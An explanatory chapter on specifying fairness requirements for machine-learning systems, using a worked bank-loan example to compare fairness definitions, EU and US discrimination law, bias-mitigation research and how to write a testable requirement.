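The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, leaves similar room for judgement. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness or selects job applicants as high-risk. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* quotes Article 10 as it stood before amendments in 2026. Providers, the organisations that develop such systems, must examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. These duties do not specify a metric or an acceptable gap.

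They also don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the dates are now as follows:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
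| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A bank therefore doesn't yet have a harmonised standard for bias that it can follow to gain this presumption.

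Data-protection law also makes it harder for a bank to look for bias. To compare refusals by ethnic group, the bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU law puts in a special category of data that organisations generally may not process. Sex and age are protected attributes outside that category, so comparisons between men and women are legally easier.

The 2026 amendments widen an exception to this rule. Previously, the AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this to deployers, the organisations that use such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. A bank that bought its credit model could now rely on the exception too. The reason given in the regulation is that bias can also result from what deployers do, which fits the argument of Selbst and colleagues.

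*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says that the processing is allowed only if it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must also limit re-use of the data, keep it secure, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data-protection authorities had asked for a narrow exception in January 2026.

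The duty to delete could be awkward for a bank that reruns its fairness test after every retraining, because each run needs group data. If the bank deletes its records of ethnicity after fixing one problem, it may have to collect them again to check whether the problem has come back.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule in the US

The US counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Federal agencies have retreated from it since April 2025, when Executive Order 14281 directed them to give its enforcement low priority.

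In hiring, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, told its staff to close by the end of September 2025 any pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. But Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, so an executive order can't abolish it, and rejected applicants can still sue. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015.

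A bank's model could have produced the same refusals throughout this period while the bank's risk of federal enforcement fell sharply. This clearly illustrates what Selbst and colleagues mean by contestability, although a change in enforcement doesn't show that the refusals became fairer.

The best-known numerical threshold in US discrimination law is the four-fifths rule, from the employee selection guidelines that the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. They also say that a smaller gap can matter if it is statistically and practically significant, and that a larger one may not if it involves very few people.

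Researchers later turned the 80 percent rule of thumb into a formula for bias. Selbst and colleagues object that the threshold is only the first step in a legal test. The employer can then show that its selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to use an equally effective method that discriminates less.

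The loan example shows why the later steps matter, although the guidelines cover hiring rather than lending. The bank approves 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.63, which is below the threshold. A model that made no mistakes would approve 80 percent and 60 percent, and its ratio of 0.75 would also be below the threshold. The bank could defend the perfect model by pointing out that it refuses only people who would default. Its defence of the actual model would be much weaker if an applicant could show that information the bank had refused to use would prevent half of the wrongful refusals in group B.

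### The engineers' reply

Engineers can answer that safety also depends on its setting, yet they still specify it. A crane's load limit assumes firm ground and moderate wind. The manufacturer states these conditions, and the operator stops work when the wind gets too strong. A bank could similarly state that its limit on unequal refusals assumes that loan officers rarely overrule the model, then track how often they do.

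In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) give this reply some support. They draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats operators, managers and regulations as parts of the system. They studied the Dutch public employment service's tender documents for software to match jobseekers with work. The documents covered security and privacy at length, including procedures for reporting leaks of personal data. But they set no minimum performance, required no bias audit, and didn't mention discrimination law or a way for jobseekers to complain about the system.

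The social setting didn't prevent the employment service from including these things. It could have asked for results broken down by sex and age as easily as it asked for reports of data leaks. The harms that De Troya and colleagues describe are predictions, because the software didn't exist yet. The service may also have already had a general complaints procedure. But the documents suggest that some failures to consider context are simply failures to write good requirements.

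Selbst and colleagues are closer to this position than their criticism might suggest. They accept that nobody can model a whole society, and they recommend drawing the boundary to include at least one technical and one social element. They also want designers to state clearly what a fairness guarantee covers. For the bank, this could mean testing the model together with the loan officers' decisions and stating that the result doesn't cover people who never applied.

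The reply works less well when people disagree about the goal. Everyone on a building site wants the crane to stay upright, so the main task is to state the conditions. The bank could state all its assumptions, and people could still disagree about whether it owes its applicants equal refusal rates. In the dispute over COMPAS, for example, the two sides used different definitions of fairness, and better documentation wouldn't have reconciled them. Somebody has to choose a definition, and the people the system is used to judge usually have little say in the choice.

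Stated assumptions also go out of date. De Troya and colleagues argue that context keeps changing and that people continually renegotiate it, so no fixed description can capture it. Loan officers who overrule 2 percent of decisions in the first month may overrule 10 percent a year later, once they have learned which scores they distrust. The bank can monitor that rate because it is on the list of assumptions, but it will miss changes that nobody expected.

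A requirement can specify how a loan model must treat people, but not whether the bank should use one. The bank's managers, its regulators and, through the law, the public need to decide that before anyone writes the requirements.

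## Which definition a requirement should use, and what meeting it costs

Suppose the bank collects better information about short contracts and retrains its loan model. For the same 2,000 applicants, the new model approves 720 of the 800 people in group A who would repay and 40 of the 200 who would default. In group B, it approves 540 of the 600 who would repay and 80 of the 400 who would default. Accuracy rises from 82 to 87 percent, and wrongful refusals in group B fall from 150 to 60. The new model satisfies some common definitions of fairness perfectly and clearly violates others, so whether the bank can call its decisions fair depends on the definition in its requirement.

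### Six definitions and the ideas behind them

In the formulas below, P(approved | A) means the probability that the bank approves an applicant, given that the applicant is in group A.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

Requiring equal approval rates reflects the moral idea that groups should share equally in a benefit. It appeals to people who think that a lower repayment rate in one group reflects past injustice, which a bank shouldn't pass on. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this definition well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify when predicting crime. The new loan model fails this test because it approves 76 percent of applicants in group A and 62 percent in group B, though the ratio of 0.82 would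 just pass the four-fifths rule of thumb.

Equal opportunity looks only at people who merit the favourable decision and requires equal true-positive rates:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

An applicant who would repay a loan should have the same chance of approval in either group. The new model meets this requirement because it approves 90 percent of such applicants in both.

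Equalised odds adds the same condition for people who would default:

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

Under this definition, each kind of mistake must be equally common in both groups. The bank passes again because it approves 20 percent of future defaulters in each.

Predictive parity reverses the question and starts from the people the bank approved:

P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B)

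An approval should mean the same thing whoever receives it. The bank's old model satisfied this definition because 90 percent of approved applicants in each group repaid. The new model doesn't, because 94.7 percent of approved applicants repay in group A and 87.1 percent in group B.

Individual fairness compares people instead of rates. In Dwork and Ilvento's formula, the relevant distance between two applicants, D, limits the gap in their chances of approval:

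|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Individual fairness follows the old principle of treating like cases alike, but somebody has to decide what makes two cases alike. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) avoids that decision with a simpler rule. Two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute must get the same answer. A tester can check this by changing the attribute and running the software again.

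Counterfactual fairness asks whether applicants would have received the same decision if they had belonged to the other group:

P(approved if in A | applicant's record) = P(approved if in B | applicant's record)

Under counterfactual fairness, nobody should lose a loan because of the group they were born into, even indirectly. Checking this takes more than changing the group field on an application. A person who had grown up in group A might have gone to a different school and earned a different income, so an analyst needs a causal model of how group membership affects those things. The definition's weakness is that nobody can observe the life an applicant would have had in another group, and two analysts with different causal models may disagree about the same loan refusal.

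Researchers usually report the group definitions as gaps. "Statistical parity difference" is the gap in approval rates, and "equal opportunity difference" is the gap in true-positive rates. "Average odds difference" combines the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, but papers calculate it in different ways. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages the sizes of the two gaps. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the gaps before taking the size, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

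A model might approve 90 percent of good borrowers in group A and 80 percent in group B, along with 20 percent of defaulters in A and 30 percent in B. It is less accurate for group B among both good borrowers and defaulters. The first formula gives a gap of 10 percentage points, and the second gives zero. A requirement that uses this measure therefore needs to include its formula as well as its name.

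### Why one model cannot satisfy them all

The bank could try to fix the two failures by changing its decisions in group B. The table shows three ways to do this, with group A's decisions unchanged.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal approval rate | Group B, equal repayment among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 540 | 600 | 450 |
| Approved, would default | 40 | 80 | 160 | 25 |
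| Approval rate | 76% | 62% | 76% | 47.5% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% | 100% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% | 40% | 6.25% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 94.7% | 87.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

To raise group B's approval rate to 76 percent, the bank has to approve 140 more people. Only 60 of the people it had refused would repay, so at least 80 of the new borrowers will default. Even in this best case, the false-positive rate in group B doubles to 40 percent, which violates equalised odds. If the bank picked the 140 at random from those it had refused, about 118 of them would default.

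The last column shows what might happen if the bank raised group B's cut-off until an approval meant the same as in group A. The bank would then turn away a quarter of group B's good borrowers.

A better algorithm wouldn't remove the conflict unless it stopped making certain mistakes altogether. To see why, let p be the share of a group who would repay, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of approved applicants who repay. Among N applicants, the bank approves TPR × p × N people who will repay and FPR × (1 − p) × N who will default. The ratio of approved defaulters to approved repayers is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives an equation that Chouldechova used to explain the conflict:

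FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A, p/(1 − p) is 0.8/0.2, or 4. For group B, it is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If TPR and PPV are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is 2.67 times as large for group A, so the false-positive rates must differ.

Suppose each group includes both future repayers and future defaulters, and the bank approves somebody in each. Equalised odds and predictive parity can then hold together in only three situations:

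- The same share of each group would repay.
- The bank approves nobody who would default, in either group.
- The bank approves nobody who would repay, in either group.

The third is useless. The second requires less than perfect prediction, though it is often described that way. A bank that approved half of the good borrowers in each group and no defaulters would satisfy both definitions but turn away 700 good borrowers.

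A similar calculation applies to demographic parity. A group's approval rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). If two groups have equal error rates but different values of p, their approval rates can match only when TPR equals FPR. Future defaulters are then as likely to get a loan as future repayers, so the bank's decisions are no better than random at telling them apart.

Individual fairness can also conflict with demographic parity, as Brun and Meliou show with a bank that lends to everyone above a certain income. People with equal incomes get equal treatment, but if one group is poorer, a smaller share of its members get loans. To equalise the approval rates, the bank must lend to some members of that group while refusing people in the other group who earn more. Refusing everyone would satisfy both definitions, but a bank needs to make loans.

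### The same conflict in COMPAS

The dispute over COMPAS, the courts' risk software, followed this pattern. The news organisation ProPublica compared error rates. Besides the nearly twofold racial gap in false high-risk ratings, it found that Black defendants who reoffended were about half as likely as white ones to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that its scores satisfied predictive parity, meaning that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend.

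Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both sides had described the scores correctly. In these records, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. A "positive" here means a high-risk rating, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas at the bank it gives someone a loan.

With those figures, the value of p/(1 − p) in the equation is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. The difference in reoffending rates alone would therefore have made the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, even if COMPAS had satisfied predictive parity and flagged the same share of reoffenders in each group. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap. The imbalance remained at the higher cut-off suggested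 by some critics, who thought ProPublica's cut-off for high risk was too low.

The arithmetic explains the disparity but does not justify it. Chouldechova considers a policy under which courts give a longer penalty to anyone rated high-risk. For people who wouldn't reoffend, the racial gap in the average penalty equals the gap in false-positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the penalties were 2 and 12 months and the false-positive rates were 40 and 20 percent, Black defendants who wouldn't reoffend would serve an average of two months more than white ones. Northpointe's definition does not account for that harm. ProPublica's does, but it does not address whether a judge can interpret the same rating in the same way for everyone.

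ProPublica's definition seems more important when a rating can put someone in jail, because the person wrongly kept there suffers the harm. But a court that equalised the error rates would have to either accept that a high-risk rating meant different things for different defendants or stop using such ratings to decide penalties.

### Passing a group test while discriminating

A model can satisfy a group definition of fairness and still discriminate against individuals by race. Brun and Meliou imagine software that recommends loans to all tall applicants and no short ones from one race, and does the reverse for another race. If each race has 500 tall and 500 short applicants, the approval rate is 50 percent for both, so demographic parity holds exactly. But changing any applicant's race would reverse the decision.

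Galhotra and colleagues found a milder version of this in real software. They tested 20 systems, 12 of which researchers had designed to avoid discrimination. One was a decision tree, a model that predicts through a series of yes-or-no questions. It was trained on US census records to predict income, with a constraint meant to stop it discriminating by gender. Men and women received favourable predictions at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart, so the tree would have passed almost any test of demographic parity. But changing only the gender in a record changed the prediction for 11.27 percent of people.

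Brun and Meliou based their warning that a constraint on gender can increase discrimination by race on the same tree. With the gender constraint, changing a person's race altered the tree's prediction in 38.4 percent of cases, compared with less than 3 percent for the four systems trained on the same data without any fairness constraint. When Galhotra and colleagues constrained the tree on race instead, its figure fell to 1.78 percent.

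The tree was an extreme case, and Galhotra and colleagues had to rebuild it because they didn't have the original code. Changing race alone can also create unrealistic people, since the rest of the record stays the same. But Chen, Sarro and colleagues later found the same side effect when they tested 11 methods for reducing bias on five datasets, in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023). Improving fairness for one attribute made it worse for another in 57.5 percent of cases on average, and in 88.3 percent at worst.

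Checking each attribute separately can also understate the gaps between groups. Chen and colleagues give an example with favourable rates of 50 percent for white men, 40 percent for non-white men, 30 percent for white women and 20 percent for non-white women. If the four subgroups are the same size, the gap between men and women is 20 points and the gap by race is 10. But the gap between white men and non-white women is 30 points, which a 20-point limit on each attribute would not catch. Comparing every subgroup reveals more of these gaps, but with several attributes some subgroups soon become too small to measure reliably.

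A bank should combine a group measure with a test that changes one attribute at a time. The second test isn't enough alone, because a model that doesn't use an applicant's race as an input always passes it, even if the model relies heavily on an address that acts as a proxy for race.

### How often bias mitigation works, and at what cost

Bias mitigation means changing the training data, the training process or a model's outputs to reduce measured unfairness. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 methods on eight prediction tasks with seven kinds of model, repeating each combination 50 times. The changes in the first five rows are statistically significant.

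| Result of applying a method | How often |
|---|---|
| Accuracy fell | 66% |
| Gap in approval rates shrank | 59% |
| Gap in true-positive rates shrank | 52% |
| Average odds difference shrank | 50% |
| Gap in the share of wrong predictions shrank | 24% |
| Fairness and performance both got worse | 25% |

Averaged over the four fairness measures, the methods improved fairness only 46 percent of the time, partly because a method designed for one definition can do badly on another. One method, for example, changes decisions close to the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group. When Chen and colleagues set it to equalise approval rates, it worsened both accuracy and the approval gap in only 1.3 percent of cases, but it worsened both accuracy and average odds difference in 22.6 percent. A team therefore needs to choose its definition before it chooses a method.

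The methods also varied greatly in quality. One of the best was reweighting, which gives more weight to some combinations of group and outcome in training. In 77 percent of cases, it either improved both fairness and performance or made a better trade-off between them than a crude benchmark, which replaces a random share of the model's predictions with the most common answer. At the bank, replacing every prediction this way would mean approving everyone. This would close every gap in approval and error rates and still be right for 70 percent of applicants, so any serious method ought to do better.

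These figures show how often accuracy fell, but not by how much. Chen and colleagues classify many of the drops as large, but they measure size against the normal variation between runs. If a model's accuracy hardly varies, a loss of half a percentage point can count as large.

In Chen, Li and colleagues' 2025 comparison of eight methods, reweighting lowered the average rate of favourable predictions from 48.9 to 44.6 percent in the advantaged group and raised it from 34.8 to 38.5 percent in the other group, which narrowed the difference from about 14 points to 6. Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum and contrast it with earlier studies of image and language tasks, in which fairness methods often narrowed gaps by making results worse for everyone.

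Some of the added approvals are mistakes. A method designed to equalise both error rates raised the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate by about 2.5 points on average and its false-positive rate by nearly 6. Chen and colleagues treat a higher false-positive rate as a benefit to the group, because its members receive more favourable decisions. That makes sense for bail, where a false positive in their data is a defendant who goes free, but much less sense for loans, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one the bank refused.

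They also tried to equalize approval rates by giving the disadvantaged group its own cut-off. This was less accurate than MirrorFair, the leading method in their study, in 24 of 32 tasks and more accurate in none. It had a smaller approval gap than MirrorFair in 19 tasks but a larger gap in true-positive rates in 21, so the conflict in the loan example also appears in real data.

Applying MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group was more promising. The advantaged group kept its original decisions, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary MirrorFair in 28 of the 32 tasks. The overall approval rate was about one percentage point higher, or roughly 20 extra loans per 2,000 applicants for the bank. But the gaps between groups were often wider, because the advantaged group no longer lost any approvals. Using a different procedure for each group could also get a lender into legal trouble.

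Results from 2026 are more encouraging for traditional methods than for language models. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* introduces a method that changes the recorded group of some people in the training data. If 800 of 1,000 people in group A and 600 of 1,000 in group B repaid their loans, the method would relabel about 333 of group A's repayers as members of group B, giving both groups a recorded repayment rate of 70 percent. In tests on ten tasks, it cut the three usual gaps by between 47 and 58 percent on average, without a significant loss of overall performance. But relabelling affects only models that take group membership as an input, and a lender may not be allowed to use that input.

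Li and colleagues compared eight traditional methods with eight that show a language model a few example records and then ask it to make the prediction. The traditional methods' gaps were 48 to 60 percent smaller on average, and their accuracy was 11 percent higher. Li and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Stronger models gave the same result, but the best models of late 2026 might do better.

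Their most useful finding is that switching to balanced test sets made the same methods look 36 to 138 percent fairer. These sets have equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable outcomes, and earlier studies had used them when reporting good results for language models. The bank's figures show how this can happen for demographic parity. If the bank tested its new model on 500 repayers and 500 defaulters from each group, the model would approve 55 percent of each group. The approval gap would shrink from 14 points to zero without any change to the model.

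Better ordinary training sometimes avoids the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared models on image tasks and on tasks that combine images with text, and found that well-tuned models without any fairness method could match or beat the specialised ones. Randomly altering the training images, a common way to make a model more robust, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. A bank's records aren't images, but the result is a good reason to tune the ordinary model properly before adding a fairness method.

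### Whether biased records create the trade-off

Most of these experiments measure accuracy against old records. If the records are biased, a fairer model can score lower even though more of its decisions are correct. Suppose the bank's records wrongly list 100 of group B's 600 good borrowers as defaulters. A model that reproduced the records exactly would score 100 percent and refuse those 100 people. A model that differed only by approving them would score 90 percent in group B, because those 100 correct decisions would be counted as mistakes.

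*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that researchers often accept that labels, the recorded outcomes, are biased, but still treat them as the truth when measuring accuracy. The trade-off they describe between fairness and accuracy is then partly one between fairness and past unfairness, which the paper calls "tautological".

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick and colleagues tested the idea with simulated data. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), they generated fair data, introduced bias, and compared models on both versions. When they measured performance on the fair data, fairness and performance rose together. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) uses this result to argue that teams should judge accuracy on fair labels. But Wick and colleagues decided what the fair labels were, so their result applies to a particular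 bank only if their assumptions hold there.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used real data to get around this problem. Their dataset covers 856 students and has two sets of labels, people's predictions of how the students would do and the students' actual results. They trained models on the predictions, which they assumed to be more biased. When they also tested the models on the predictions, more fairness came with less accuracy. When they tested the same models on the actual results, fairness and accuracy tended to improve together. This is the best evidence that the trade-off can be an artefact, but it comes from one small dataset, and Defrance and colleagues accept that the actual results probably still contain some bias.

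The argument applies less well to other kinds of bad data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the disadvantaged group widened the gap in true-positive rates much more than removing the group's records did. *How to be fair?* also found that selection bias, which affects who gets into the records, behaves differently from wrong labels. Correcting the labels isn't enough, because a model that looks fair on a skewed sample may not be fair to the whole population.

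The trade-off can also occur when the labels are correct. In the loan example, the repayment figures are correct by assumption, and a perfect model would approve 800 people in group A and 600 in group B. A model that satisfied demographic parity would have to make at least 200 mistakes, for example by lending to 200 people in group B who will default. But the perfect model would satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity, so how much accuracy a bank must give up depends heavily on which definition of fairness it uses.

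Real models are imperfect, and even requiring equal error rates can reduce accuracy if the bank knows less about one group. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves that if the available data separate good and bad outcomes less clearly in one group, imposing a group definition on the best model lowers accuracy for at least one of the groups. The paper also gives conditions under which collecting more data eases the conflict between fairness and accuracy. Better records of short contracts might help the bank in this way, and it would then not need to treat group A worse just to match the error rates in group B.

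A bank should therefore ask where its labels come from before giving up any accuracy. Repayment records are a better standard than loan officers' old decisions, but they are also open to question. If the bank used to charge group B higher interest, some of those borrowers may have defaulted because of the higher rates.

### How to choose

Some researchers, including Luciano Baresi and colleagues, have arranged the choice as a decision tree, in which a team reaches a definition by answering a series of questions. For the bank, one question might be whether it trusts its records of who repaid. If it doesn't, demographic parity would at least avoid that problem, because it doesn't use those records, while equal opportunity and predictive parity both do. Another question might be which mistake does the most harm. If wrongful refusals matter most, equal opportunity fits, and if harmful loans matter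 too, equalised odds fits better. If investors or loan officers rely on a score to mean the same thing for every applicant, the bank also has a reason to want predictive parity.

A decision tree is useful because it makes a team give reasons, but the result can depend on the order of the questions. A bank that first asks whether it has promised equal access to credit may choose demographic parity before anyone mentions loan defaults. The tree also requires a single answer at each step, but the people involved may disagree.

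To find out which definitions of fairness people support, Burda and van Otterloo (2026), in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, turned six definitions into 12 plain statements about a hiring system and asked 51 people how far they agreed. Respondents broadly supported equal error rates and leaving out sensitive attributes, but were divided on demographic parity when different shares of each group are suitable for the job. Burda and van Otterloo used the answers to recommend a set of fairness requirements.

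The two popular principles are hard to satisfy together. Leaving out sensitive attributes, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, still leaves their proxies in the data, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which unfairness stayed at a similar level. Many methods that do equalise error rates require data on which group each person belongs to. Respondents who endorsed both principles may not have realised that a company might have to choose between them. Also, 51 people can't represent all job applicants, let alone loan applicants.

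A more informative survey would show people consequences. It could give them the table of options for group B and ask whether they would accept 80 more defaults in that group in return for equal approval rates and 60 fewer wrongful refusals. It should include applicants from both groups as well as bank staff, and report their answers separately. If most people changed their minds after seeing the numbers, the bank would know not to rely on agreement with general principles.

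Other disagreements are about facts that a bank could investigate. It could follow refused applicants for a year to see whether they got a similar loan elsewhere, and follow defaulters to see how badly defaulting affected them. If most refused applicants found another lender within a week, while defaulters lost their homes, false positives would deserve more weight than false negatives.

The bank could also check its labels by lending to a random tenth of the people its model refuses. It would make 62 extra loans per 2,000 applicants, and about 48 of them would default if the example's figures are right. The trial would be expensive and would put some borrowers in difficulty, so the bank would need to keep the loans small.

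A bank that can mostly trust its repayment records has good reason to make equalised odds its main requirement. Equalised odds protects good borrowers from unequal refusals without rewarding the bank for making loans that people can't repay. The bank should still publish approval rates, and repayment rates among approved applicants, so that people who prefer another definition can see what they give up under this one. No trial or survey can determine whether the bank owes group B more loans because discrimination elsewhere has made its members poorer. That depends on who should pay to put the injustice right, and the bank's shareholders and applicants may strongly disagree about that.

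## How to write a fairness requirement that can be checked

A bank that has chosen equalised odds must still write the requirement so that a programmer can implement it and a tester can check it. Nguyen and colleagues define fairness requirements as explicit, verifiable statements of how an AI system should treat individuals or groups in a particular context. They add that most industry efforts rely on checklists and team discussions instead.

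### What "treated fairly" leaves open

In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Qusai Ramadan and colleagues give an example of a requirement that falls short of this standard. It says a loan system must ensure that applicants are "treated fairly regardless of their financial background". Everyone at the bank can interpret this differently, so hardly anyone there would object to it.

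"Treated fairly" could refer to approval rates, wrongful refusals or several other things. A tester who thinks fairness means equal error rates would pass the bank's retrained model, and one who thinks it means equal approval rates would fail it.

"Financial background" might mean income, employment history or place of residence, each of which can be a proxy for a protected attribute. Read literally, the phrase would also stop the bank from considering whether someone can afford the repayments. The bank presumably wants to consider some parts of an applicant's finances and ignore others, but the wording doesn't specify which.

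Even "applicants" is unclear, because it may or may not include people who abandon the form halfway. "The loan approval system" could mean the model alone or the model together with the loan officers who overrule it. Ramadan and colleagues also point out that the requirement leaves out the law on lending.

They list four things that a well-specified requirement should settle. The right-hand column gives possible answers for the bank.

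| Element | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| The people to protect | Everyone who submits a complete application for a personal loan |
| The protected attributes | Membership of group A or B |
| The attributes that the bank may justifiably use, even if they affect the groups differently | Income, existing debts and payment history |
| The notion of fairness | Equalised odds |

A team could easily forget to list the justifiable attributes. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a driving test, which an authority may refuse to a blind person even though disability is normally a protected attribute. If the bank doesn't list its exceptions, one programmer may remove income because it differs between the groups, while another keeps home address because it improves the model.

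### The loan requirement rewritten

These four elements are not enough for a test. A tester also needs to know the exact metric, the largest acceptable gap, which applications to count over what period, and how many people a result must cover. Somebody has to be responsible for the result, and the team should agree in advance on what will happen if the system fails. A full version for the bank might read:

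> In each half-year, the bank's final decisions on complete applications for personal loans must stay within these limits. Among applicants who would repay, the shares that the bank refuses in groups A and B must differ by no more than five percentage points, and neither share may exceed 12 percent. Among applicants who would default, the shares that the bank approves must differ by no more than five percentage points. The bank may consider income, existing debts and payment history. It may consider time in the current job only together with the type of contract. It must not consider group membership or home address. The head of lending is responsible for these limits and must not release a version that exceeds them.

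The matching user story is much shorter: "As someone in group B who can repay a loan, I want the same chance of approval as someone in group A who can repay, so that I can buy a home or start a business." A tester can't check it without acceptance criteria, the conditions under which a team agrees that a story is finished:

1. An applicant "would repay" if they never fall three months behind during the first year of a loan.
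2. The bank gives small trial loans to a random tenth of the people it refuses. The test report counts each of them ten times, to represent the refused applicants who got no loan, and doesn't treat a trial loan as an approval.
3. Each of the four rates covers at least 300 people whose outcomes the bank knows. With fewer, the result is "not enough data", which is not a pass.
4. Before release, testers run the new version on earlier applications. After release, they use final decisions, including any changes by loan officers.
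5. The model's inputs don't include group membership or home address, and they include time in the current job only if they also include the type of contract.
6. If the live system exceeds a limit, the head of lending restores the last version that passed within five working days. If loan officers caused the gap, a second officer must approve every change they make to the model's decisions.

### Reasons for the choices

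The new version changes the meaning of the original because it protects group membership instead of financial background. An analyst would first have to ask whoever wrote the original what they were worried about. If they wanted to protect contract workers in both groups, the requirement should compare contract workers with permanent employees. That requirement would be as easy to check, but it could lead to a different system.

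The 12 percent cap is there because a bank could otherwise close the gap by treating group A worse. If it refused a quarter of the good borrowers in each group, the rates would match, but it would turn away 350 of the 1,400 good borrowers. The retrained model refuses 10 percent of the good borrowers in each group, which is within the cap.

The five-point tolerance is easier to judge as a number of people. Five percent of the 600 good borrowers in group B is 30 people for every 2,000 applications, or 360 a year if the bank receives 2,000 applications a month. A manager who accepts "five points" might hesitate over 360 people. But a tolerance of zero would fail nearly every system, because small differences arise by chance. The limit is also weak at low rates, where it would allow the bank to refuse 2 percent of good borrowers in group A and 7 percent in group B, three and a half times the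 rate for group A.

The minimum of 300 people suits a bank of this size. The smallest category is future defaulters in group A. Each month the retrained model approves 40 of them and refuses 160, of whom 16 get a trial loan. The bank observes the outcomes of these 56 people a month, or 336 in half a year. A smaller bank would need a longer period to reach 300. The trial loans give only an estimate, since someone might repay $500 and still default on $10,000.

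The biggest practical drawback is that the bank gets the first full result 18 months after release, because it has to wait a year to see whether the last borrowers of each half-year repay. If a fault as harmful as the original model's appeared on the first day and went unnoticed until then, the bank would wrongly refuse 1,620 extra people in group B. The bank should therefore also check approval rates and loan officers' changes every month, and investigate any sudden shift.

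The requirement also has rules about inputs because the limits on error rates would not stop the bank from using home addresses. Contract type is a harder case. It is also a proxy, since short contracts are more common in group B, but it is worth allowing here because it lets the model interpret a recent job change differently for contract workers. If using it did harm group B, the harm should show up in the error rates.

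The head of lending is responsible because that person can delay a release when fairness conflicts with a deadline.

### Decision trees, goals and cards

Several methods can help a team make such choices. *Understanding Fairness Requirements for ML-based Software* (Baresi, Criscuolo and Ghezzi, 2023) sorts interpretations of fairness into a taxonomy and provides a decision tree for choosing between them. The tree has six questions, which lead to 12 definitions (Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang, 2026, *Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning*).

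The first question in the tree is whether past knowledge is relevant. If it isn't, the team looks at the predictions and which attributes are legitimate. If it is, the team decides whether it is concerned with wrong predictions, correct ones or both. A team concerned with wrong predictions then chooses between positive and negative ones and decides how conservative the system should be. A team concerned with correct predictions decides how to balance them against past decisions.

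Two people at the bank could reasonably give different answers to the opening question. One might answer "no", thinking of the loan officers' old decisions, and the other "yes", thinking of the repayment records. A facilitator would need to ask about each kind of record separately.

Criscuolo and colleagues extend the tree with seven causal definitions. One of them, equality of effort, compares how much people in each group would have to change to reach the same result. For example, applicants in group A might need an income of $40,000 to have an 80 percent chance of approval, while similar applicants in group B need $46,000. Applicants can easily understand this difference, but calculating it requires a causal model, as does calculating counterfactual fairness. Criscuolo and colleagues say their extended tree still needs validation in real use. A decision tree gives the bank only the name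 of a definition, so the team still has to choose the groups, the tolerance and the rest of the requirement.

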